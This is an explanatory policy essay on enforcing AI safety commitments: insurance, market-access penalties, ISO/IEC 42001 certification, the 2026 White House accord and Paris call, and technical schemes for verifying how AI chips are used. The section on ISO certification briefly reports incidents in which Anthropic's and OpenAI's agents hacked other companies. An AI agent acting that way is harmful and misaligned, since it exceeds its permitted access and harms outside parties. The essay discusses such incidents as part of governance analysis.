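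Insurers can make a standard binding before anything goes wrong, by charging more to those who ignore it or refusing to cover them. American fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s, when electric wiring was new and often caught fire, and its tests became a condition for selling many electrical goods. Fires were frequent enough for insurers to learn which precautions worked. Severe AI accidents are rare so far, and an insurer without good data may prefer to exclude the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, and insurers that use them have no reason to check anyone's safety tests for the excluded risks.

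### Market access as the penalty

Countries without leading AI developers can still threaten to close their markets. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) proposes that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members jointly require tests before release and independent audits as a condition of market access. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a related call for an international AI agency.

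Countries can more credibly threaten to exclude developers that refuse an assessment if they act together and share a standard. For example, an assessment might cost $5 million and a developer might earn $2 million a year in each of ten countries. If only one country required the assessment, the developer would leave that country. If all ten required it and accepted the same assessment, the developer would comply, because it would otherwise lose $20 million a year. If each country insisted on its own assessment, the developer would leave them all, because ten assessments would cost $50 million.

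But the ten countries would face a game of restraint too. A country that quietly admitted untested models would get new products earlier and might attract investment. Cihon warned of a race to the bottom in which countries compete for AI companies by keeping oversight light. A common standard would make defection easier to see, though the other countries would still have to respond to it.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

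ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI standard that companies can most readily cite as proof of good conduct. Certification comes from a certification body that the company hires, not from ISO. The body's auditors first review the company's documents, then visit to check whether staff follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with an audit each year in between. In 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the certification bodies.

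The auditors check a management system. They look for an AI policy, named people with responsibility, assessments of risk and of the effects on people, internal audits, and a process for correcting problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company states which apply and justifies any it leaves out. The company also chooses the scope, so a certificate may cover one product and omit the research laboratory.

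None of this requires a model to reach a given score on a safety test. Two certified companies could set very different limits on dangerous capabilities and both keep their certificates by following their own procedures. In the game above, a certificate is good evidence that a company has a process for deciding whether to run the test, but weaker evidence that the company ran it.

There seems to be no study that compares AI incidents at certified and uncertified companies. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. Anthropic and OpenAI have since disclosed incidents in which their agents hacked other companies, according to a Reuters report relayed in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The certificate did not prevent hacking by Anthropic's agents, but nobody knows how many incidents the company would have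 had without it.

Evidence from older management standards is mildly encouraging. Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) and found that joining ISO 14001, the environmental standard, improved their compliance with environmental regulations. They tried to account for careful firms being more likely to join. But the standard may have helped mainly by organising the facilities' efforts to obey laws backed by inspectors and fines, and most AI developers face no comparable body of law.

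### The White House accord and the Paris call

Two agreements from autumn 2026 combine developers' promises with very little law. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers: internal controls on a model's abilities and behaviour, a team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. Hindustan Times reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it is not legally enforceable.

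The accord also does not define a breach. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it establishes no common auditor or single test method, though the companies will meet regularly to set standards. For now, each company can decide what counts as "robust internal controls", a phrase The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes from the text. A company with weak controls could therefore pass an audit that checks only whether they work as intended.

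Even an unenforceable promise can have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission has often acted against companies that broke their published privacy promises, arguing that they had deceived customers. It could try the same approach with safety promises, but it would have trouble proving that a company's controls were not "robust". If the signatories' meetings produced an exact standard and the companies publicly promised to follow it, a breach would be much easier to prove. The companies therefore have some reason to keep the text vague.

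France hosted the signing of the Paris call on 9 November. The full text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating and managing the risks of frontier models, which "would be supported by common technical standards". It also commits them to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Developers promise ways to shut down models within their control.

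| | White House accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | United States | Nine, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom |
| Developers that signed both | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Who sets the standards | The companies | National authorities establish or recognise them |
| Outside check | External auditor or evaluator | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" |
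| Penalty in the text | None | None |

Sources differ slightly on who signed the declaration. The Dutch government's list (Government.nl) has nine states and nine companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six states and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adding Sakana AI. The Dutch government signed the declaration, so its list is probably more reliable. Both lists omit the United States and China, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting. Google and Meta also did not sign.

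The Paris call is stronger on paper because it gives public authorities a role in choosing the standards and overseeing compliance. But OpenAI and Anthropic now compete with Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, none of which has made these promises. If a Paris standard became expensive to follow, the two companies would be like the developer that follows alone and gets a payoff of 1. Their home government, which could penalise them most easily, has not signed. According to Stanciuc, the French group CeSIA told reporters that the call lacks teeth. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué contains no timetable or sanctions.

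Parts of the call may work without sanctions. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format in a shared public repository. They also saw value in classifying incidents the same way. These are mostly coordination problems, and outsiders can easily check whether the repository exists and who has contributed to it. "Strict compliance" will depend on what each government does at home. France and the Netherlands can act through the EU's AI Act, while Japan's prime minister said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

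## How open specifications could help verify the use of compute

A government that doubts its rivals' promises about AI needs something it can check, and the leading candidate is compute. The term covers the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and the amount of calculation they perform. Verifying a claim means checking it with evidence that doesn't depend on trusting whoever made it. For compute, that evidence would have to come from devices inside a rival's data centre, so both sides would want to know exactly how those devices work.

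### What makes compute a candidate

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for building rules around compute. Large training runs are detectable because they need a building full of chips and a great deal of electricity. Governments can deny others access to compute by restricting sales of advanced chips. Compute can also be measured by counting the arithmetic operations a chip performs. Training data and algorithms are much harder to track because anyone can copy them onto a hard drive.

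The EU's AI Act already uses such a count. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on numbers with a fractional part. Ansari points out that rules like this depend on developers' self-reported figures, and that the EU, the UK and the United States all lack an independent technical way to check them. A national regulator can at least demand records and question staff, but rival governments can't do that to each other's companies.

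War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Each could still train models of any size, but neither would surprise the other.

Compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same number of operations, and a chip's activity doesn't show whether its user wants to repair a security flaw or exploit it. A rule about compute can therefore limit the scale of AI development or make it visible, but it reveals little about the purpose.

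Within one country, a cloud provider could report how customers use its chips, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, doubt that rival powers could find an organisation they would all trust to look inside their data centres. A monitoring device would raise the same problem of trust if only one side knew how it worked. Chinese officials would suspect that an American monitor was sending secrets to the US, and American officials would suspect that a Chinese monitor was reporting whatever its owner wanted.

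If both governments can read the specification, each can check what the device records and what it sends out. Being able to read MCP's specification gave outsiders little control over the protocol, but it should be more useful here because each government mainly wants to be sure of what the device does.

### Counting to 10²⁶

Suppose two governments agree to declare any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and one of them has a cluster of 100,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. It spends part of its time waiting for data, however, so it achieves only 40% of the peak on average. Engineers call this share utilisation. The cluster performs

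100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second,

and reaches 10²⁶ after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Any measure of compute depends on what counts as an operation. A chip can store a number in 16 bits or, less exactly, in 8 bits, and it can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations in the same time. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for 8-bit integers. The peak for 16-bit numbers is about half that.

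Utilisation is ambiguous too, because it depends on whether repeated calculations count. To save memory, developers often throw away intermediate results and calculate them again later. If they do this throughout the model, about a quarter of the operations are repeats, so a cluster with 40% utilisation when repeats are counted has 30% when they are not.

| What the rule counts | Operations counted per second | Days to reach 10²⁶ |
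|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations performed | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 29 |
| 16-bit operations performed, without repeats | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 39 |
| 16-bit operations the chips could have performed | 10 × 10¹⁹ | 12 |
| 8-bit operations performed, each counted as one | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 14 |
| 8-bit operations performed, each counted as half | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 29 |

The same 16-bit training run could cross the threshold after 12 days or after 39, depending on how compute is counted. Counting the computation the chips could have done is the easiest method to verify, because an inspector only has to know how many chips there are and how long they were available. But this method also counts time when the chips were idle.

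The choice favors some governments over others. A government whose developers train mostly with 8-bit numbers would want each 8-bit operation to count as half an operation. This resembles the earlier game with two formats and unequal gains.

The governments also need a rule for adding up the work of different chips. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a chip performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to a neighbour, which performs another 1,000 and sends the result back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 between them. They propose that each chip keep a separate count for every chip whose work it has used.

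The rule also has to define which work counts as part of a model's training, including whether to count abandoned attempts or the operations another model used to write some of the training text. A developer could also report training operations as work done to serve customers. If it attributed only 20% of the cluster's 10²⁶ operations to training, it would report 2 × 10²⁵ and stay well below the threshold. Verification therefore has to identify the kind of work as well as the amount.

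The two governments should settle these definitions before they choose a limit, because the definitions affect how strict a limit of 10²⁶ would be. They would also have to update the definitions as chips change. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, for example, can also calculate with 4-bit numbers.

### Attestation step by step

A verifier who wants to rely on a chip's count first has to know which software produced it. Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity, software and settings. It works roughly as follows:

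1. When the chip starts, a small part of it called the root of trust runs first. Its starting code is fixed in the silicon, so nobody can change it with a software update.
2. The root of trust measures the next piece of software by calculating its hash, a short string of digits that changes if anyone alters the software. Each piece can then measure the next one before starting it.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The root of trust signs this number and the measurements with a private key stored in the chip. The number shows that the report is new and not a copy of an old one.
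4. The verifier checks the signature, using a public key that the manufacturer has vouched for. It then compares the measurements with published reference values. If they differ, the chip is running something other than the approved software.

If the approved software is secret, a matching hash shows only that the chip started with the software the manufacturer wanted. With open source code that anyone can compile into exactly the same program, a rival government can read the code, calculate the hash itself and know what a chip with that hash is running.

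Several existing specifications cover parts of this chain.

| Part of the chain | Specification or technology | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring and signing inside the chip | Caliptra | Counting operations |
| Roles, and the information that passes between them | The IETF's attestation architecture | Which software to approve |
| Protecting software and data while a chip uses them | Confidential computing from Intel, AMD and Nvidia | Protection against the owner's physical access |

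Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into larger chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started it. Its hardware design and firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) are public, so a rival can at least examine the part that signs the report.

The IETF published its attestation architecture in 2023 as RFC 9334. In this architecture, a device called the attester produces the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. The relying party might be a regulator, which can leave the technical comparison to a separate verifier. *EnclaveX* (2026) applies these roles to AI servers. The main processor signs a report of the software it started with, and another report shows whether the AI chip is a genuine Nvidia chip running in its confidential mode.

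Confidential computing keeps software and data encrypted and isolated from whoever operates the server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, it also encrypts the links between AI chips in a multi-chip system. The AI chip releases its encryption keys only after the reports pass the check. This is progress since April 2025, when Petrie and Aarne found that Nvidia's early version covered only a single server.

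Verifying a cluster of 100,000 chips requires more than a valid report from each chip. If every chip sends one, the verifier knows that each started with approved software, but not which chips worked together or how many operations they performed. It also doesn't know whether other chips, which sent no report, took part in the same training run. A specification for attesting a whole cluster would have to link the reports to one another.

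Physical access is a more basic problem. Confidential computing protects a customer's data from software attacks, such as those by someone who has taken over the cloud provider's system. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that this design does not protect against physical attacks, which is why chipmakers offer it together with cloud companies that guard the buildings. Under a treaty, the building's owner is the party under suspicion, so inspectors could not rely on the owner's guards to prevent such attacks.

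### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, to deal with both problems. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned their work. Their design would put each AI chip and its memory in a protected enclosure, together with a small guarantee processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. One enclosure could hold several AI chips.

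The guarantee processor can read the data and instructions that enter and leave the AI chip. It signs statements about what the chip has done, and exchanges signed messages with the guarantee processors of other chips. A cluster could then certify that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, without revealing the exact number, the model or the data.

To link the chips in a cluster, the operator would declare in advance which chips may exchange data. The guarantee processors would encrypt the data so that only those chips could read it, and would send the operation counts with it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the counts for a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes, which is very little for an AI cluster. The counts for 100,000 chips would take up about 3 megabytes.

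Encryption is a bigger burden. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting its traffic with its memory would take about 11%. The 11% figure is a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure.

The guarantee processor could also check the AI chip's work by recalculating a random part of it and comparing the results. A Blackwell chip has 192 main processing units, so a guarantee processor with about 1/192 of the chip's computing power could keep up with one of them.

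The enclosure is meant to stop the owner from interfering with these checks. A tamper-evident enclosure shows whether someone has opened it, which may be enough if inspectors visit. A tamper-responsive one erases the secret keys when it detects an attempt to get in, and can permanently disable the AI chip. This matters most if the guarantee processor also enforces rules, for example by refusing to continue a training run without approval. Whoever can sign the processor's updates would then have power over other countries' data centres.

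Petrie and colleagues want the design fully open because a hidden flaw might let an owner run undeclared work, or let a foreign government spy on the owner or shut down its chips. The guarantee processor can be much simpler than the AI chip and separate from it, so a company such as Nvidia could keep its own chip designs secret while everyone examined the guarantee processor.

The enclosure is harder to build to an open specification. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on the market with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American security standard for cryptographic equipment. There is little public information about how these devices resist tampering, probably because their makers rely partly on secrecy. An open enclosure would have to withstand a state that knows exactly how it works. It would also have to handle the heat from AI chips, which give off far more than most sealed security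 devices. Nobody has shown publicly that such an enclosure can be built.

### Recording the traffic instead

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the American non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya recommends that researchers stop trying to build AI chips that two rivals can both trust. He notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The system he proposes could be added to existing data centres.

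A verification system could use network taps, which copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers. A tap calculates hashes of the traffic and sends only these to the verifier, while the servers' owner keeps the data. The verifier can later pick some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. Because any change to the data would change its hash, the owner can't pass off different data as the original.

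The requested data would stay in the owner's data centre and go to a sealed room with at least three separate computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each would repeat the recorded calculation and check it against the rules. A short result would go to the verifier only if all three agreed.

Neither side has to trust the other's computers, because the verifier relies on its own and the owner can watch everything the verifier sends out. Simple optical splitters, made of fused glass fibres, would copy the signals to both sides. An inspector can examine the splitters under a microscope, which is far easier than checking billions of transistors.

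This approach still needs specifications that both sides can read. The two sides would have to agree on how much traffic goes into each hash and what a result may disclose. Recalculation needs detailed rules as well. A computer rounds its results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The owner would therefore have to record details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip handled at once. The two sides also need a procedure for mismatches, since a faulty cable can cause a mismatch that looks like cheating.

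The great advantage of checking random samples is that the effort doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. If a share *p* of the records breaks the rules, and every check of such a record catches it, the chance of finding at least one in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% break the rules | Chance of detection if 0.1% break the rules |
|---|---|---|
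| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

A small undetected share may not matter much. The cluster in the earlier example could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If each record represented the same amount of work, 0.1% of the records would represent 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about one-eightieth of the threshold.

In the longer run, Cankaya thinks zero-knowledge proofs could replace the sealed room. Such a proof lets the owner show mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret data. The method is still slow. One system needed 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 chip to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). At that rate, ten chips could produce about 1,100 proofs a day. If all were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.28% of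 the requests broke the rules. A much larger model would need more chips for the same assurance.

Cankaya's system doesn't need chips that all parties trust, but relies heavily on guards, cameras and inspections instead. The taps are useless if data can get around them, so somebody has to watch the cables and everyone who enters the building. He invites readers to find mistakes in the draft, and parts of it, including taps for the fastest links, still need engineering tests.

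### Pilots, costs and readiness

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that records traffic and repeats calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat those methods, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

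The arrangement at Lucid is encouraging because the developers don't decide which failures become public. But Amodo's account comes from companies with a stake in the technology and gives no results. A rack holds dozens of chips, so even a successful pilot would be far smaller than a cluster of 100,000 chips.

Another project comes from export policy. In February 2026 the Emirati AI company G42 announced plans to develop a system for securing American chips in its data centres. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI* (Combs, 2026) quotes a US official who called it a pilot for a potential voluntary model and said it would use "cryptographic tracking and end-user verifications". The system is meant to reassure the US government about who uses the chips, and the announcement does not give G42 a way to verify anything about American data centres. The project may still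 produce useful technology, but mutual verification between rivals is harder.

The available figures are mostly estimates and goals:

| Task | Estimate or goal | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt known tamper-evident methods to AI chips | 2–10 person-years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Design an open guarantee processor | 10–40 person-years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Develop a working flexHEG outside the chip companies | $10 million–$100 million | Petrie and Aarne |
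| Build flexHEGs into new chips and replace the old ones | 3.7–7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Develop and widely deploy meters built into chips | 5.5–8 years | Ansari |
| Add taps and recalculation to existing data centres | Weeks or months; under 10% of the hardware's cost | Cankaya's goals |

Developing a flexHEG would cost $100 million at the upper estimate, while the 100,000 chips in the example would cost $3 billion if each cost $30,000. Time is a tighter constraint than money. If a leading chipmaker began in January 2027, Petrie and Aarne's estimate implies that built-in flexHEGs would displace older chips at the frontier between late 2030 and late 2034. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, so they also looked at quicker options. The most promising is to replace the network card, which handles traffic between servers, with one that contains a guarantee processor.

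Ansari rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale. Cloud providers' billing records and rough monitoring of power use are ready now, while meters that count operations on the chip still need research and development. In general, the mechanisms that a treaty would need most are the least mature. Some existing chips count their operations, and a regulator could use those counters if the company cooperated. But Nvidia designed them to find faults, so they would offer weak protection against an owner who wants to falsify the count.

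### From an open design to the chip in the rack

An open design shows what a chip should do, but not whether the factory followed the design or whether the chip in the rack came from that factory. Attestation can't confirm either point, because it relies on the root of trust. All the later checks depend on this small part of the chip, which could sign a false report if it had been altered.

Petrie and colleagues suggest taking some chips apart and comparing them with the design documents. Suppose 1% of the cluster's 100,000 chips contain an altered guarantee processor. By the same sampling formula, inspectors who take apart 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, if they can recognise every altered chip they examine. This would destroy 0.3% of the cluster's chips, worth $9 million at $30,000 each.

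But inspectors may not recognise an altered chip. If they notice the change in only one in ten altered chips, the chance of finding any in the same sample falls to 26%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists matching a scanned chip to its design as an open research problem. Cankaya reports that researchers have also demonstrated alterations that leave the layout unchanged and are nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

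Open source code doesn't fully solve this problem either. Before a factory can make a chip, engineers have to turn the code into a physical layout, often with building blocks that the manufacturer keeps confidential. Inspectors with a microscope would need that layout to make a good comparison, even if the code is open for programmers to review.

How much these uncertainties matter depends on what each side fears. A verifier worried about secret training can tolerate a few altered chips. If 1% of the chips in the example went uncounted, those 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. An owner worried about espionage has to be stricter, because one altered device in the wrong place might leak a valuable secret. Sampling therefore reassures the verifier more than the owner. The owner needs tight control over everything the monitoring devices send out, which is a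 strength of Cankaya's design.

Inspectors themselves also have to choose the chips, preferably from the racks, and then make sure nobody replaces the ones they leave behind. Seals and cameras help. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that some Cold War seals could be defeated, but think it would be hard to tamper with a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

Using independent manufacturers reduces reliance on any one factory. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting guarantee processors from several manufacturers in each device and comparing their outputs. If each of three manufacturers has a one-in-ten chance of having had its processors altered, and these risks are independent, there is a 2.8% chance that at least two are affected, which is enough to corrupt a majority vote. The risks would not be independent if all three used the same flawed design or the same factory. An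 open design that everybody copies makes a shared flaw more likely, though also easier to find.

The checks could also run on FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Their regular structure should make physical changes easier to spot, and a manufacturer that doesn't know the final configuration will find it harder to plan a useful alteration.

Cankaya takes independent manufacture further by giving each side its own computer in the sealed room. The verifier no longer needs to compare the owner's chips with a design, because it can repeat the calculation on hardware it trusts. But a government needs a secure supply of chips before it can trust its own computer, and building that supply takes years and a lot of money. A small state would probably have to borrow a computer from an ally, so it could have the full specification and still depend on a stronger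 country to use it.

These methods don't have to be perfect because, as with skipped safety tests, even a moderate chance of being caught can deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. Ansari therefore argues for tamper-evident hardware, comparable to the monitoring of nuclear materials, rather than hardware that nobody can break into.

### Undeclared chips and remaining doubt

Even perfect monitoring of every declared data centre would miss a secret one. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into checking the declared use of chips and checking that there is no large undeclared use. An open specification helps mostly with declared use. Petrie and colleagues suggest finding undeclared chips by monitoring the factories that make advanced chips and keeping an international register of powerful ones.

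Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in AI chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These need much less preparation. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, so an agreement signed soon would have to rely mostly on people.

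More monitoring also reveals more secrets. According to War on the Rocks, in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also be spies. The two governments failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

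Three and seven were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of a seismologist's calculation. Two governments that used Cankaya's system would face a similar choice between 300 checks and 3,000. Engineers could specify how to draw the sample and what counts as a failed check, but the governments would have to agree on how many checks to run.

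## Who would control open specifications for compute?

Two governments could agree on how many checks to run and still disagree about the device that runs them. A published specification describes how the device should work, but it does not settle which software the device will run next month or who can certify that a new model of the device meets the specification. Whoever makes those decisions could weaken the checks, or use them against a chip's owner, without changing the specification.

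### Five powers outside the text

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia uses American-designed AI chips, each sealed together with a guarantee processor that follows an open specification. Someone must first certify that the device meets the specification. Someone must then hold the private keys used to authenticate each device, approve updates to its firmware and publish the reference values for approved software. Afterwards, someone will read its reports.

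| Power | Chip vendor | One government | Industry consortium | Several governments jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the keys | Has the experience, but its home government can put pressure on it | Rivals would fear forged identities | Members can watch one another, under one country's law | Forgery takes collusion, but replacing a lost key is slow |
| Approving updates | Quick repairs, and a free hand to change the rules | Can tighten the rules for foreigners alone | Quick repairs, with rules that suit members | Hard to abuse, easy to block |
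| Publishing reference values | Knows exactly what it shipped | Can leave out a rival's software | Can compare several vendors' lists | Each can recalculate the values |
| Certifying devices | Marks its own work | Can keep foreign makers out | Members judge competitors, or each other's friends | Each can inspect, but disputes cause delay |
| Reading reports | Learns about its customers' business | Gains intelligence on other countries | Learns about competitors | Each learns only what all have agreed to reveal |

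Some of these powers are much easier to share than others. With open code, all governments can calculate the reference values for themselves, so they would soon notice a false entry on the official list. Reports can go to several readers. A signing key is harder to share because it must stay secret and anyone with a full copy can sign alone. Governments that want to share this power therefore have to require several signatures.

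Ansari describes a design in which thousands of small circuits spread across a chip each check a licence against a public key in read-only memory. Because nobody can change that key after manufacture, whoever holds the matching private key can grant or refuse licences for as long as the chip lasts, even if relations with its owner's country collapse.

Governments can also put pressure on a consortium. RISC-V International, which maintains an open instruction set for processors, moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because some members worried about American trade restrictions. In 2023, American lawmakers nevertheless called for restrictions on American companies' work on RISC-V with China. Being based in a neutral country gives a consortium limited protection if its engineers and suppliers are still subject to the courts of one side in a dispute.

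### Four signatures out of five

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, propose that a guarantee processor should accept new firmware only if at least *k* of *n* authorised parties have signed it. Any *n* − *k* + 1 parties could then block an update by refusing to sign. With five authorised parties, blocking an update takes two of them if four signatures are required, or three if three are required.

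A high threshold protects against bad updates but makes good ones harder to pass. Suppose each key-holder has a 10% chance of signing a harmful update, because of theft or pressure, and a 10% chance of failing to sign an urgent repair. If the five act independently, the odds are as follows:

| Signatures required | Key-holders needed to block | Chance that a harmful update passes | Chance that an urgent repair fails |
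|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

Governments don't act independently, however. Suppose the five are the United States, two of its allies, China and Brazil. If three signatures are enough, the United States and its allies can rewrite the rules for Chinese data centres over China's objections. If four are needed, they must win over China or Brazil, but China still has no veto. China and the United States would probably each insist on one. Requiring both their signatures plus any two others would give them vetoes but not the other three.

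The rule for changing the signing requirements matters just as much. In the *Interim Report* design, each update can also change who the signatories are and how many must sign. If three of five signatures are enough, three signatories could approve an update that removes the other two. A higher threshold for changing the list would prevent this, but if all five had to sign, a signatory that turned hostile could never be removed against its will.

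Key-holders could also do harm by refusing to sign. Because owners might ignore updates they dislike, Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips should stop working unless their licence is renewed regularly, perhaps every three months. If renewal takes four signatures, any two key-holders could shut down every chip in the system by withholding theirs. The proposed safeguard is a permanently approved version of the firmware that owners could always return to, and which might limit only the size of a cluster. But somebody would have to choose that limit at the start, before anyone knows how much algorithms will improve, and any security flaw in that version would also be permanent, because nobody could withdraw it.

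Joint control of a key has worked elsewhere. Since 2010 ICANN, the organisation that manages the internet's domain names, has used a similar rule to protect the master key for authenticating them. The key is kept at two sites, each with seven volunteers from different countries. At least three of a site's seven must take part before anyone can use the key there, and ICANN broadcasts these ceremonies. In February 2020 one ceremony was delayed until a locksmith had drilled open a faulty safe. The arrangement has lasted, which is encouraging, but the volunteers are not rival governments, and both sites are in the United States.

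Joint signing appeals to rivals that have no third party they both trust, mainly because each can block a change by refusing to sign. It offers less to a small country without a key, which would run chips under rules that five other governments could change.

### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers are closer than any international body to assigning some of these powers, and they would give most of them to the US Commerce Department. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced AI chips to China.

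The bill's supporters want to stop chip smuggling, which is a real problem. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times finding that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in three months. Typically, a shell company in a third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on and disappears. The agency that enforces the export controls has few people to investigate. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes the United States as in an AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) also suggested that better detection could allow looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries.

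One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip returns a reply signed with its own key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. For a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least about 26 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't speed the reply up. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key and puts it in another device near the server.

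The bill leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. Bill Huizenga, the Republican who leads the bill in the House, offered a version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), allows on-site audits, declarations by companies the department considers reliable, or landmark servers. The department would have a year to impose a requirement. It could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. After a further assessment, it could demand stronger mechanisms, possibly as late as the end of 2030 if the law passes this year.

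The system is still not open to the countries where the chips go. The text requires public consultation but not a public specification, and it gives foreign governments no say in any decision. It also exempts chips inside the United States. That makes sense for catching smugglers, but it means a Malaysian official could not use the system to learn anything about an American data centre.

Huizenga's version says only that nothing in the section directs the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (software that disables a chip outside a permitted area) or a location mechanism that needs hardware changes; it does not forbid them. Another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers, so a foreign buyer would have to trust future administrations to use those powers with restraint.

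Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible in March 2026. But Bill Foster, the bill's Democratic co-lead, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could certainly meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

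Nvidia has since made Foster's account more plausible. On 30 November it said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software, which already covers more than 100,000 processors, verifies which chips a provider has and where they are. For now, Nvidia writes the software and one government, through the US Commerce Department, audits the results. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* calls Nvidia's new openness to export limits a notable shift.

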